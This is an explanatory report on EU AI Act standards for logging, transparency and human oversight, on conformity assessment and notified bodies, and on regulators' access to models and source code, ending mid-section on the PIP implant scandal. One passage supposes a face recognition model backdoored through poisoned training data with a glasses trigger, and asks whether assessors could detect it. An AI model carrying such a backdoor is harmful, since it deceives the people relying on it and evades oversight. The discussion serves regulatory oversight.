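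ISO/IEC 12792 could still gain legal effect indirectly. JTC 21 is writing the harmonised standard on transparency, which Portail Qualité lists as a separate draft, prEN 18229-2. If the harmonised standard requires providers to document particular elements of the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy, and the Commission cites the harmonised standard, the presumption of conformity would come from that standard and its Annex ZA. The taxonomy would be a normative reference in that standard. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells its edition of ISO/IEC 12792 from €155.30.

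## What do the European drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight require?

JTC 21 is writing its own standards on logging, transparency and human oversight in the prEN 18229 series, the "AI trustworthiness framework". The drafts on logging and human oversight have reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. Each has an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to the Act, so they could give a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites them.

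### How one draft became four

The series began in April 2024 as a single project. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2024), the German project record, describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields and users.

By February 2026 the AI trustworthiness framework had two parts. According to ETUC, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute's project page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows a third part on "transparency and human oversight" from 11 March, so JTC 21 had apparently decided by then to treat logging separately. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates a separate project on human oversight to 29 May. Portail Qualité listed the first three parts under their new titles in July, and DIN records the start of Part 4 in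 August.

| Part | Subject in February 2026 | Subject now | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Entered the enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | In development in July 2026, with no public text |
| 3 | None | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

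No part now has "robustness" in its title.

JTC 21 does not appear to have published a reason for the split, but separate parts reduce the risk of delay. National bodies vote on a draft as a whole, and the quality management standard failed its first vote. In a combined document, a dispute about transparency could have held up the logging clauses, which have an international standard to build on. The Commission can also cite each part as soon as it is ready. However, some subjects belong in two parts. For example, whether a recruiter can interpret a score concerns both transparency and human oversight.

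Some official and professional guidance also still uses the old numbers. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, refers readers of its guideline on human oversight to Part 1. So does VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, on a page about AI in healthcare. Part 1 now covers logging, so a manufacturer who follows their advice will buy the wrong part.

The logging draft entered the enquiry more than 15 months after the due date in its catalogue entry, 12 February 2025. The entry gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires. If citation then takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, providers could rely on the standard from about the end of August 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply.

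### What the logging draft counts as an event

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the enquiry draft of Part 1, defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in circumstances. According to a note, an expected change that fails to happen is also an event. For example, if the recruitment program should check its own accuracy every Monday and one week the check does not run, the missed check is an event. The note is useful because an ordinary log gets a new line when software runs, so it can easily miss a failure to run.

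The draft gives examples of events:

- changes in the input, such as a sensor reading or an alarm from a connected device;
- changes in performance, accuracy or the use of computing resources;
- changes in security status;
- changes in how the system stores data, or in measures of the data's quality.

The draft says only that events "can include" these, and its definition excludes almost nothing. A computer goes through an enormous number of state changes while ranking one applicant, and a log of all of them would be useless. Whether a log is useful therefore depends on the rules for choosing events.

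The draft's list of purposes that logging capabilities must serve, from identifying risks to letting deployers monitor operation, is nearly a copy of Article 12. A later clause adds more by dividing events into five groups and setting requirements for deciding exactly which ones to log. Another clause covers continually reassessing that choice. An assessor can at least ask the provider what it logs for each group.

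For remote biometric identification, the draft has separate clauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed a match. These follow the list in Article 12, so the assessor knows what to look for. But how much a log shows can still depend on the definition of "operational use", which the draft gives as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. If a system at a railway station runs without interruption for all of March, that seems to be one use, with one start time and one end time. If a police force searches for 40 suspects in separate sessions, that would be 40 uses. Both logs could satisfy the clause, but the station's would show much less about when anyone was looking for whom.

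### Traceability means checking the version and the purpose

The draft takes its general definition of traceability from EN 18286, which defines it as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, including how people specified, developed, tested and operated it. A note narrows the term for Article 12, where the logs must allow someone to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

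This is much easier to test than "traceability" alone. To help show which model is running, the program can simply log a digital fingerprint of its model and settings each time it starts. If the fingerprint matches the one in the technical documentation, the model is the one the provider assessed.

The second point needs more information. Suppose an employer uses the recruitment program to decide which existing staff to make redundant. The inputs are still CVs and the outputs are still scores from 0 to 100, so a log of inputs and outputs might look normal. The log would also have to record context, such as the vacancy each ranking was for.

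An assessor could test both points with a blind trial. The assessor runs the program 20 times, using an old version in some runs and ranking current employees in others. A colleague who sees only the logs then has to identify those runs. A committee could set a pass mark, for example that the colleague must find all of them without flagging any normal run.

The note also sets a low standard for what a log must explain. An applicant might have received a score of 30 because the program misread a date on her CV. If the assessed version was running on a genuine vacancy, the account would be sufficient under the note, even if nobody could tell from the log why the score was so low. The note mentions only authorities and providers, although under Article 12 logs should also help deployers monitor the system. Other clauses cover deployers, but this definition doesn't help an employer investigate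 one strange score.

### Traceability levels and retention

The provider must decide how much traceability its system needs, given its intended purpose. It does so partly by answering a table of questions about each "hazardous situation" it has identified, meaning a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. Each answer determines whether an additional requirement applies.

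In the first row, if the harm is irreversible, the provider has to retain logs "until the harm can be identified and attributed". The free sample of the draft ends in this row, and national standards bodies sell the rest. The contents list gives the headings of the later clauses on storage and retention, log protection and privacy.

The first row could extend the Act's six-month minimum considerably. Suppose a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour, and doctors typically discover such mistakes after 18 months. Logs deleted after six months would be gone before anyone knew to look for them. The retention period would have to satisfy

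T ≥ max(6 months, time to identify the harm + time to attribute it)

The calculation is simple, but an assessor may not know which detection time to use. If most missed tumours come to light within 18 months but one in twenty takes four years, it is unclear from the wording which figure applies. Two assessors could reasonably demand retention periods that differ by years. Specifying a percentile, such as the time by which 95% of cases come to light, would solve this where data exist.

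It is harder to tell whether the extra retention requirement applies to recruitment. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights that the person is unaware of, so it covers an applicant whom the program rejected because of her age, even if she never finds out. Her harm is arguably irreversible, since someone else now has the job, but a provider could answer that she can apply for other jobs. With that answer, the requirement would not apply.

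The table also applies only to situations that the provider has identified, so the quality of the logs depends on the quality of the risk assessment. A provider that overlooks a danger has fewer duties, at least until it reassesses its choices or an assessor notices the omission.

Keeping logs longer also increases the risk to privacy. The draft borrows a definition of de-identification as removing the link between identifying details and a person. A provider could strip names from the logs after six months and keep the rest for years. That would protect applicants from some misuse of their data, but an applicant who later suspected discrimination might be unable to find the entry about herself. Replacing names with a temporary code, and storing the key separately, would be a reasonable compromise.

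### How an assessor could test the recording clause

Clause 5.2.1 requires the AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. This requirement specifies an object (the AI system) and a property (automatic recording), but no method or pass criterion. The assessor would have to supply the method and criterion, perhaps with help from other clauses.

For the recruitment program, a test might go like this (with invented numbers):

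1. The assessor takes the provider's list of events to log and checks it against the five groups in the draft.
2. On a test copy of the program, the assessor causes 300 events of the listed kinds. Some are ordinary, such as scoring an applicant. Others are failures, such as preventing the Monday accuracy check.
3. The assessor matches each event with a log entry, and confirms that the program created the entry without human help.
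4. The assessor installs an update, runs the program under heavy load and repeats the exercise.

If the log contains all 300 events, the program passes, but it could still miss up to 1% of events, at 95% confidence. For a program that should record 100,000 events a year, that would be up to 1,000 missing entries. If the log contains 299 events, a strict assessor would fail the program, while a lenient one would attribute the missing entry to chance and pass it. A stated tolerance, with a rule that certain events must never be missing, would lead both assessors to the same result.

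The phrase "throughout its life cycle" is also a problem. The draft defines a life cycle as running from inception to retirement, but a program cannot record its own inception because it does not exist yet, so no system could pass if the phrase is read literally. The drafters presumably mean the period from some point in testing or sale onwards, and Article 12 itself refers to the system's lifetime. The enquiry is a good opportunity to correct this by adding a date or milestone that tells assessors where to start.

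Despite these faults, this clause is one of the better ones because the assessor can trigger an event and see what happens. Most disputes would be about which events to include.

### Why the draft needs ISO/IEC 24970

The logging draft has three normative references: EN 18286 on quality management, prEN 18228 on risk management and ISO/IEC 24970 on logging.

According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one fits it into the legal framework and adds the table that leads to a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 applies to AI systems in general, and the European enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers common logging capabilities, requirements and "a supporting information model". An information model sets out what kinds of information a record contains and how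 they relate.

In the recruitment example, Part 1 would help the provider decide whether a change of model version belongs in the log, and ISO/IEC 24970 could help it decide how to describe that change. A common log structure would make inspections much faster. Without one, an authority examining ten recruitment programs might have to learn ten log formats, and software for checking one log would not work on the next.

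The final text may not include the information model. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the project record that now covers the final draft, mentions capabilities and requirements but no model. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an EU standards database entry for the same draft, still mentions the model. DIN's description may be abridged.

According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, so it is ahead of Part 1. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, may be the bigger problem, because Part 1 takes its definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation from it and it was still in development in July. If a later version changes how providers identify hazardous situations, different traceability requirements could apply even if the logging draft stays the same.

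An assessor would need all four documents to check a log fully. In its request, the Commission tells drafters to avoid chains of references, and this arrangement is close to one. But copying the same rules on risk into every part would be worse, because the copies would soon differ.

### The transparency draft is not public

Part 2 should turn Article 13 into clauses, but its text is not public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives only its scope, which covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems", mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The scope statements of the other parts are almost identical apart from the subject, so this one does not show how Part 2 deals with the phrase "sufficiently transparent".

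The working group sent its combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to the Commission early in 2026. JTC 21 may have rewritten the transparency clauses since then, so a company would be unwise to design a product around a leaked or remembered version.

The other parts cover small pieces of Article 13. Both public drafts have a clause on instructions for use. The clause in the logging draft probably covers how deployers collect and read the logs, and the one in the human oversight draft probably covers the measures that overseers have to carry out. Article 13 requires instructions on both subjects. But no public draft has a separate clause on the general duty to design a system whose output deployers can interpret.

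### What the human oversight draft covers

Part 3 reached the national bodies about two months after Part 1. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British draft for comment to 30 July, and DIN published the German edition, priced from €105.20, on 7 August. The contents list is free and detailed enough to show what the draft covers, but not how strict its clauses are.

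According to DIN's contents list, the draft's first clauses cover identifying risk scenarios, the time people have to react, and choosing and documenting measures. The draft then covers reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. A recruiter who checks a sample of last week's rejections is reviewing results afterwards. Intervention and continuous monitoring matter more for a machine that could injure someone within seconds.

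One clause sensibly covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. If a system blocks a fraudulent payment in 50 milliseconds, no one could press a stop button in time, so it would be better to acknowledge this and require a review afterwards. But providers could also use the clause as an easy excuse for avoiding real-time oversight, so its effect depends heavily on how they have to prove infeasibility.

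#### Understanding the output

Two clauses address whether overseers, whom the draft calls "designated persons", can understand the system's outputs. One covers support for interpreting outputs and the other covers training material. An assessor can easily check that a screen has an explanation panel and that a training course exists, but only a test with real overseers would show whether either helps them understand the outputs.

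The draft gives little space to automation bias and interpretation. Its clauses on them start on page 21, and the next subject begins on page 22. The main clause on human oversight runs from page 13 to page 26. A page or two could contain a good requirement to test comprehension, but hardly a full method with rules on samples, questions and scoring.

#### Intervening

The draft has separate clauses for four kinds of intervention, which a recruiter could use as follows:

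- to disregard an output, the recruiter ignores the ranking and reads the CVs;
- to override it, the recruiter moves an applicant from the rejected list to the shortlist;
- to reverse it, the recruiter undoes a rejection that the program has already processed;
- to put the system into a safe state, the recruiter stops it without losing applications or sending half of the rejection letters.

An assessor can test each of these by trying it. Reversal is the most difficult, because restoring an applicant's status in the database does not recall the letter or reopen a job that someone else has accepted. A good clause would need to specify which effects the provider must be able to undo.

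Working controls are also useless if people cannot get to them in time. If the program warns the recruiter about a fault five minutes before it sends rejection letters, the recruiter has only those five minutes to stop them, perhaps with 200 other alerts on the screen. The draft has clauses on reaction time and on "overload and conflict", so an assessor should have grounds for testing the controls under realistic pressure rather than one at a time.

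#### Resisting over-reliance

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, and another on "testing for automation bias". The testing clause could go further than Article 14, which requires only awareness, because someone can know about a bias and still be subject to it.

A proper test needs a comparison group. For example, the assessor prepares 20 pairs of applicants in which the program wrongly ranks the weaker one first. Recruiters who cannot see the ranking choose the stronger applicant in 17 pairs on average, while those who can see it do so in 11. The ranking therefore causes about six more mistakes per 20 pairs. Without the first group, the assessor would see nine mistakes and could not tell how many the program caused and how many were due to difficult pairs.

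The heading does not show whether the provider must run an experiment like this, or what it must do if the result is bad. A limit on additional mistakes would keep badly biased products off the market, but it would be as hard to justify as a pass mark for comprehension.

#### Leaving oversight to the deployer

Providers can leave some oversight measures to deployers. A software company could write "a trained recruiter must check every result" in the instructions and treat all the remaining risk as the employer's responsibility. The draft has a clause on the conditions for such measures and another called "limitations on residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after other measures. If the second clause caps the risk a provider may pass on, it could be one of the most valuable in the draft. An assessor would still have to rely on the provider's estimate of that risk or make a new one.

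#### Biometric identification

The clauses on remote biometric identification are again the most concrete. With some exceptions, Article 14 forbids a deployer to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The draft has a clause on using technical means to stop the system from outputting matches that nobody has reviewed. An assessor could try to release a match with no reviewer, with one reviewer, and with the same person logging in twice, and the system should block the release each time.

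Another clause requires mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. The second check adds much less if the second reviewer can see that the first clicked "confirmed". The assessor can test this by logging in as the second reviewer and seeing whether the first reviewer's decision is visible.

### Which kind of requirement dominates?

The table sorts the 43 requirements named in the two public drafts into process, document and performance requirements, leaving out introductory and general clauses. Where the wording is behind a paywall, the table relies on the headings, so some classifications could be wrong.

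| Subject of the clauses | Process | Document | Performance | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1: Logging** | | | | |
| Automatic recording | 0 | 0 | 1 | Which events the test includes |
| Traceability level, events to log and reassessment | 7 | 0 | 0 | Whether the provider's reasons are good enough |
| Storage, retention and protection | 0 | 0 | 2 | When harm becomes identifiable |
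| Biometric identification records | 0 | 0 | 4 | Where one use ends and the next begins |
| Technical documentation and instructions | 0 | 2 | 0 | Whether readers can use them |
| **Part 3: Human oversight** | | | | |
| Risk scenarios, reaction time and choice of measures | 6 | 0 | 0 | Whether the scenarios are complete |
| Review, alerts and continuous monitoring | 0 | 0 | 3 | Which measures a system needs |
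| Measures left to the deployer | 1 | 2 | 0 | How much risk remains |
| Automation bias | 1 | 1 | 0 | How much bias is acceptable |
| Interpretation of outputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | Whether the support works |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state | 0 | 0 | 4 | Which effects must be reversible |
| Biometric identification reviews | 1 | 1 | 3 | Whether reviewers are competent |
| Technical documentation and instructions | 0 | 2 | 0 | Whether readers can use them |
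| **Total** | **16** | **9** | **18** | |

Performance requirements are narrowly the largest group. Moving the three clauses on review, alerts and monitoring to the process column would reverse the order, so the exact totals matter little. Both drafts contain far more requirements that an assessor could test on a real product than EN 18286 does.

The process requirements matter more than their number suggests, because they determine the content of most performance requirements. The provider's risk assessment influences which events the log contains, how long the provider keeps it, which interventions overseers need and how quickly they must react. An assessor could confirm that a program records every event on its list and stops within the planned time, yet miss that the list is too short and the time too long. The biometric clauses depend less on this assessment, because the Act itself specifies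 what to record and how many people must review a match.

The performance requirements also mostly concern what the machine does. The exceptions are the clauses on automation bias and on interpreting outputs, which concern the overseer's thinking and are among the least certain to have a pass mark. As with the comprehension test, the committee could require providers to run a controlled test and publish the results in the instructions for use without setting a pass mark.

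## Who checks that a system conforms, and what do they examine?

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment. The AI Act sets out two procedures of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Recruitment, credit scoring and exam scoring systems need only internal control, so nobody outside the company has to examine them before they go on the market.

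### Which systems need an outside assessor?

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control | No |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | Provider chooses between Annexes VI and VII | Only if the provider wants one |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | Yes |
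| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The product law's own procedure, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements | Usually |

The legislators limited outside assessment partly because notified bodies had little experience with AI. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

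"Biometric" here covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of such a system must use a notified body if:

- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist;
- it has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but it has not applied them;
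- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

The relevant standards cover the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as logging, transparency and human oversight. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard cited so far, mainly supports Article 17, so a face recognition company cannot avoid a notified body just by following it. If the Commission cites no other standards and writes no common specifications before 2 December 2027, every company that launches a new biometric system after that date will need a notified body.

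The position is less clear if the Commission has cited a standard on logging but none on transparency. A provider could argue that it has applied every available standard. If that argument succeeded, nobody outside the company would check transparency, even though it is the requirement that lacks an agreed method. The rule for regulated products explicitly requires standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements, but the rule for biometrics does not, so lawyers could defend either reading.

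A vague standard could do more damage in biometrics than in recruitment, because it would let a biometrics provider avoid outside assessment as well as giving it a presumption of conformity. This applies even to face recognition for the police. When such a system goes through Annex VII, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, but a provider that has fully applied the standards can choose internal control instead.

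Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrote Article 43(3), which covers regulated products. The assessment must now also cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires. If a product is also used for a purpose listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

### What the provider checks under internal control

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider has to:

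1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements;
3. verify that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

For the recruitment program, someone at the software company would read the test reports and compare them with Articles 8 to 15. If the file contains a comprehension test in which 46 of 50 recruiters read the scores correctly, the reviewer has to decide whether that is good enough. Annex VI relies on the tests the company has already run and recorded, and does not call for a new one at this point.

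Annex VI also does not require the reviewer to be independent of the developers. The engineer who designed the comprehension test could run it, write the report and approve the result. A well-run company would separate these jobs, but an outsider could not tell whether a given company had.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The declaration lists any harmonised standards the provider claims to have followed, but an employer cannot learn from it how the system performed in the tests.

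The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An authority can check a narrow plan, such as "the program retrains every month on new interview results, and its error rate stays below 8%". A plan that allows "continuous improvement of ranking quality" would cover almost any change, and under internal control the provider decides whether the plan is specific enough.

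### What a notified body can examine

A notified body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, it may then require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model.

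Suppose a company wants to sell a face recognition system for railway stations and has tested it on 50,000 passport photographs. The notified body could object that station cameras produce blurred images of faces seen from above, and ask for a test on station footage. If the company supplies only 200 short clips, the notified body could film its own volunteers and run the system on them.

A notified body has to test the system itself only if it is not satisfied with the evidence it is given. If it finds the passport photographs convincing, it can approve the system without running it. A standard that specified the test images would leave less to the assessor's judgement.

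### When can an outsider look inside the system?

Under the Act, the closest thing to an inspection of a high-risk system's internals is the notified body's access to models and the authorities' access to source code. Article 74 sets the conditions for access to source code, and Mishcon de Reya reproduces them.

| | Notified body (Annex VII, point 4.5) | Market surveillance authority (Article 74(13)) |
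|---|---|---|
| What it can obtain | Access to the "training and trained models", including relevant parameters | Access to the source code |
| Which systems | Biometric systems assessed under Annex VII, and regulated products that a notified body assesses | Any high-risk system under its supervision |
| Purpose | Access is necessary to assess conformity with the high-risk requirements | The same |
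| What must come first | All other reasonable means of verification are exhausted *and* have proved insufficient | Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation are exhausted *or* have proved insufficient |
| Form | A reasoned request | A reasoned request |
| Protection for the provider | EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets | The Act's confidentiality rules |

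#### Access to the model

Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training. In a neural network they include the weights, which together with the network's design determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone with access to the parameters could, in principle, study the computation behind a match rather than just the result.

The conditions are strict, and it is not obvious how a notified body would meet them. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the face recognition system mistakes anyone wearing glasses with a particular pattern for an authorised employee. Article 15 requires measures against this kind of attack. A test on 100,000 ordinary photographs would not reveal the tampering, because nobody in them wears the glasses. The notified body could argue that its tests are insufficient and that it needs access to the model. The provider could reply that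 a review of the training data would also expose the tampering, so other reasonable means remain.

A notified body must also justify its reasoned request for access to a model, but the evidence of a hidden fault may be in the model it has not yet seen. A standards committee could list the faults that ordinary tests cannot rule out, which would give the notified body grounds for access without first having to suspect the particular company.

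Harmonised standards could also narrow that access. If a company has followed a cited standard that requires nothing of the model's inner workings, the notified body will struggle to explain why it needs the parameters to assess conformity. Even if the request succeeds, Annex VII does not specify what the notified body should do with the parameters. It could check that the model is the version described in the documentation, or run it on far more images than the company would otherwise allow, but neither task involves understanding how the model works.

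#### Access to source code

No notified body assesses the recruitment program, so the model-access rule never applies to it. The first outsider with a legal right to inspect it is the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* summarises the authority's powers, which include accessing documentation, working remotely, and obtaining the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its tasks.

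The authority can access the source code more easily than a notified body can access the model, since it only has to show that the other checks are either exhausted or insufficient. But source code reveals less about modern AI. The authority will find a rule in the code if a programmer wrote it there, such as one that deducts ten points for a gap in employment. If a neural network instead learned to penalise such gaps from past hiring decisions, the code will show how the company trained the network, but not what the network learned.

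It is unclear whether an authority can also demand the weights. Annex VII mentions parameters but Article 74 does not, and a provider would argue that the legislators left them out deliberately. The authority could answer that Article 74 leaves intact its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which include demanding technical data relevant to compliance, and buying samples and reverse-engineering them. The authority's argument seems stronger, but no court can have tested it on the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because they do not apply yet. The AI Office has a clearer power to order access to the systems it supervises directly.

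The authority faces another obstacle if the recruitment program runs on another company's large language model, because the software company may not have the information the authority needs. Under Article 75, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, an authority that cannot finish its investigation for this reason can ask the AI Office for the information. The Office must supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

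#### Equality bodies

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can use the file too. If an equality body suspects that the program discriminates against older applicants, it can request the documentation it needs to do its job. Since the 2026 amendment, these requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. If the documents do not show whether the program discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. This may be an applicant's most realistic way to get an independent test, although the Act gives applicants no right to demand one.

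### What EN 18286 requires and what it leaves out

Both procedures start with the quality management system, so EN 18286 will matter to almost every provider. CEN-CENELEC's draft of October 2025 shows how the standard works, though the published version may differ.

The draft defines quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements. It notes that ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, differs by including customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a recruitment program that satisfies employers can still be of poor quality if it doesn't meet the regulatory requirements.

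The company must write a strategy that explains how it will comply. The draft then has clauses on, among other things:

- staff competence and responsibilities;
- design, development, verification and validation;
- data management and product documentation;
- suppliers and changes to the system;
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents;
- dealing with failures to meet a requirement.

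Verification is defined as confirming "through the provision of objective evidence" that a system fulfils specified requirements, and a note allows that evidence to come from reviewing documents. Validation also involves checking that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. If the company requires its instructions to state how often each score band leads to a successful interview, someone can verify this by finding the statement. Validating it would mean checking whether the statement is enough for a recruiter to use the score properly, which is much closer to what Article 13 requires.

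Verification and validation together take up about a page of the draft, judging by its contents list. The draft has no normative references, so a company can follow it without buying the standards on logging or transparency. It lists transparency among the essential requirements, and a company may rely on cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution for each requirement. Annex B explains how the document relates to the other harmonised standards.

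This lets the company choose its method, but it must still comply. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that the standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as choosing from a list of controls. He expects the standard to give notified bodies common criteria and make their assessments more consistent. That is plausible for the management system, but two notified bodies could agree that a company has a good procedure for testing its instructions and still disagree about whether recruiters understand them.

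CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as part of a broader suite of standards. Until the others are ready, the company has to work out for itself how to handle what they will cover.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A company may already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which shows that a certification body audited its AI management system and found that it met that standard. The certificate does not show that the company's products comply with the AI Act.

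An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how the organisation works, not whether a particular AI system meets Articles 8 to 15. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity, even for the quality management system, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

For example, an auditor might confirm that the recruitment software company has a policy on informing users, a manager responsible for it and records of annual reviews. The company could deserve its certificate even if its newest program fails Article 13 of the Act because the instructions leave out the error rate.

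The certificate is still useful because the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can reuse many of its procedures and records. But even a certificate for EN 18286 would cover only the management system, so under internal control the company would still have to assess the program itself.

### Standards for the assessors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more consistent, but it does not turn them into assessments of products.

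ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help people design assessment schemes for AI systems themselves. A scheme sets out what assessors examine, which methods they use and how they decide. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the committee draft had passed with comments (its newsletter misprints the number as 42107). The document offers a high-level framework and guidance, so anyone writing a scheme for recruitment software would still have to choose the tests.

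SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, was also voting on a more specific project for assessing functional correctness, meaning how accurately a system performs its task. The proposed project would build on the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059. That model also includes transparency, but the project covers only correctness, which is easier to measure.

The planned European standard on conformity assessment is prEN 18285, "AI Conformity assessment framework", which Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026. JTC 21's 2024 technical report on the subject sets no requirements. The standard could be valuable if it settled practical questions that Annexes VI and VII leave open, such as when an assessor may rely on the provider's tests, how many cases to check, and when other means of verification are exhausted. Without common answers, a provider that needs an Annex VII assessment has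 a reason to look for the least demanding notified body, because Article 43 generally lets it choose any of them.

### How many notified bodies are there?

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act is probably still small, because member states were slow to set up their conformity assessment frameworks. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives no total, but providers can look up current designations in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies.

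The amendment also introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Some codes cover the product law or biometric use, and others cover the technology, such as systems that process images, generative AI and "emerging" AI, which includes agents. A body that wants to assess face recognition would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for images and video. No code covers the ability to analyse a model's parameters, so a provider cannot tell from the codes whether a notified body could use the access that Annex VII allows.

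The Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of some systems under the AI Office's supervision, which could include an emotion recognition system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays, so it depends on the same pool of assessors as everyone else.

Market surveillance also needs staff. The TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that Germany's implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the upper house, in July 2026. The law concentrates AI market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency. The association, which represents testing companies, welcomed this and called for capable surveillance authorities to be set up quickly.

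Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices can help with the shortage. They may assess the AI in those products if their current designation already covered certain requirements, including independence and technical competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end before the rules for AI in products start to apply on 2 August 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so bodies that apply in time can probably continue, but neither text specifies what happens to a body whose application is still pending in August 2028.

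## Has certification in other fields found the faults it was meant to find?

The AI Act's assessment routes come from EU product law, so the record of older certification schemes gives some idea of what to expect. The three cases below concern breast implants, diesel cars and hiring software. People remember them because something went wrong, so they can show how a faulty product passes but not how often certification works.

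### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants across Europe. EU law required a notified body to audit its quality system and examine its design file, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. The file named a medical gel from a specialist supplier. Nearly all the gel PIP used was a different one, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), a report by the French health products agency, Afssaps, and the health ministry. At least 90% of the substitute was silicone oil that PIP bought from distributors of industrial chemicals.

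TÜV Rheinland audited PIP 12 times between July 1997 and 27 January 2010 and reached a favourable conclusion every time. Seven weeks after the last audit ended, French inspectors visited the factory and found the wrong raw materials. The auditors had judged PIP's quality system on evidence PIP gave them, and PIP concealed its records of the substitute gel.

Afssaps inspected PIP because surgeons were reporting ruptured implants and someone had tipped off the agency. A surgeon in Marseille raised the alarm in November 2008, wrote again in October 2009 and got an answer in March 2010. The agency also received photographs of containers of an unapproved raw material, one labelled with PIP's name. It still gave the company five days' notice of the inspection, because its inspection division did not yet suspect fraud. The inspectors therefore found the fraud without surprising the company, and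 Afssaps doubts that an unannounced visit alone would have exposed such a well-organised fraud. Knowing which containers to look for probably helped the inspectors more than surprise would have.

Incident statistics were only a weak warning. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported ruptures in about 0.11% of PIP's implants, compared with 0.12% for one competitor. Another 85 ruptures had happened by then, enough to more than double PIP's count, but nobody reported them until after the agency suspended sales in March 2010. By the end of 2011, PIP's reported rate was 0.94%.

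About 300,000 women in 65 countries are thought to have received PIP implants, according to The Local's *Breast implants* (2014). In France, ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced Afssaps, counted 14,990 women who had their implants removed by December 2012 and 5,048 who had at least one implant failure.

#### The Schmitt ruling

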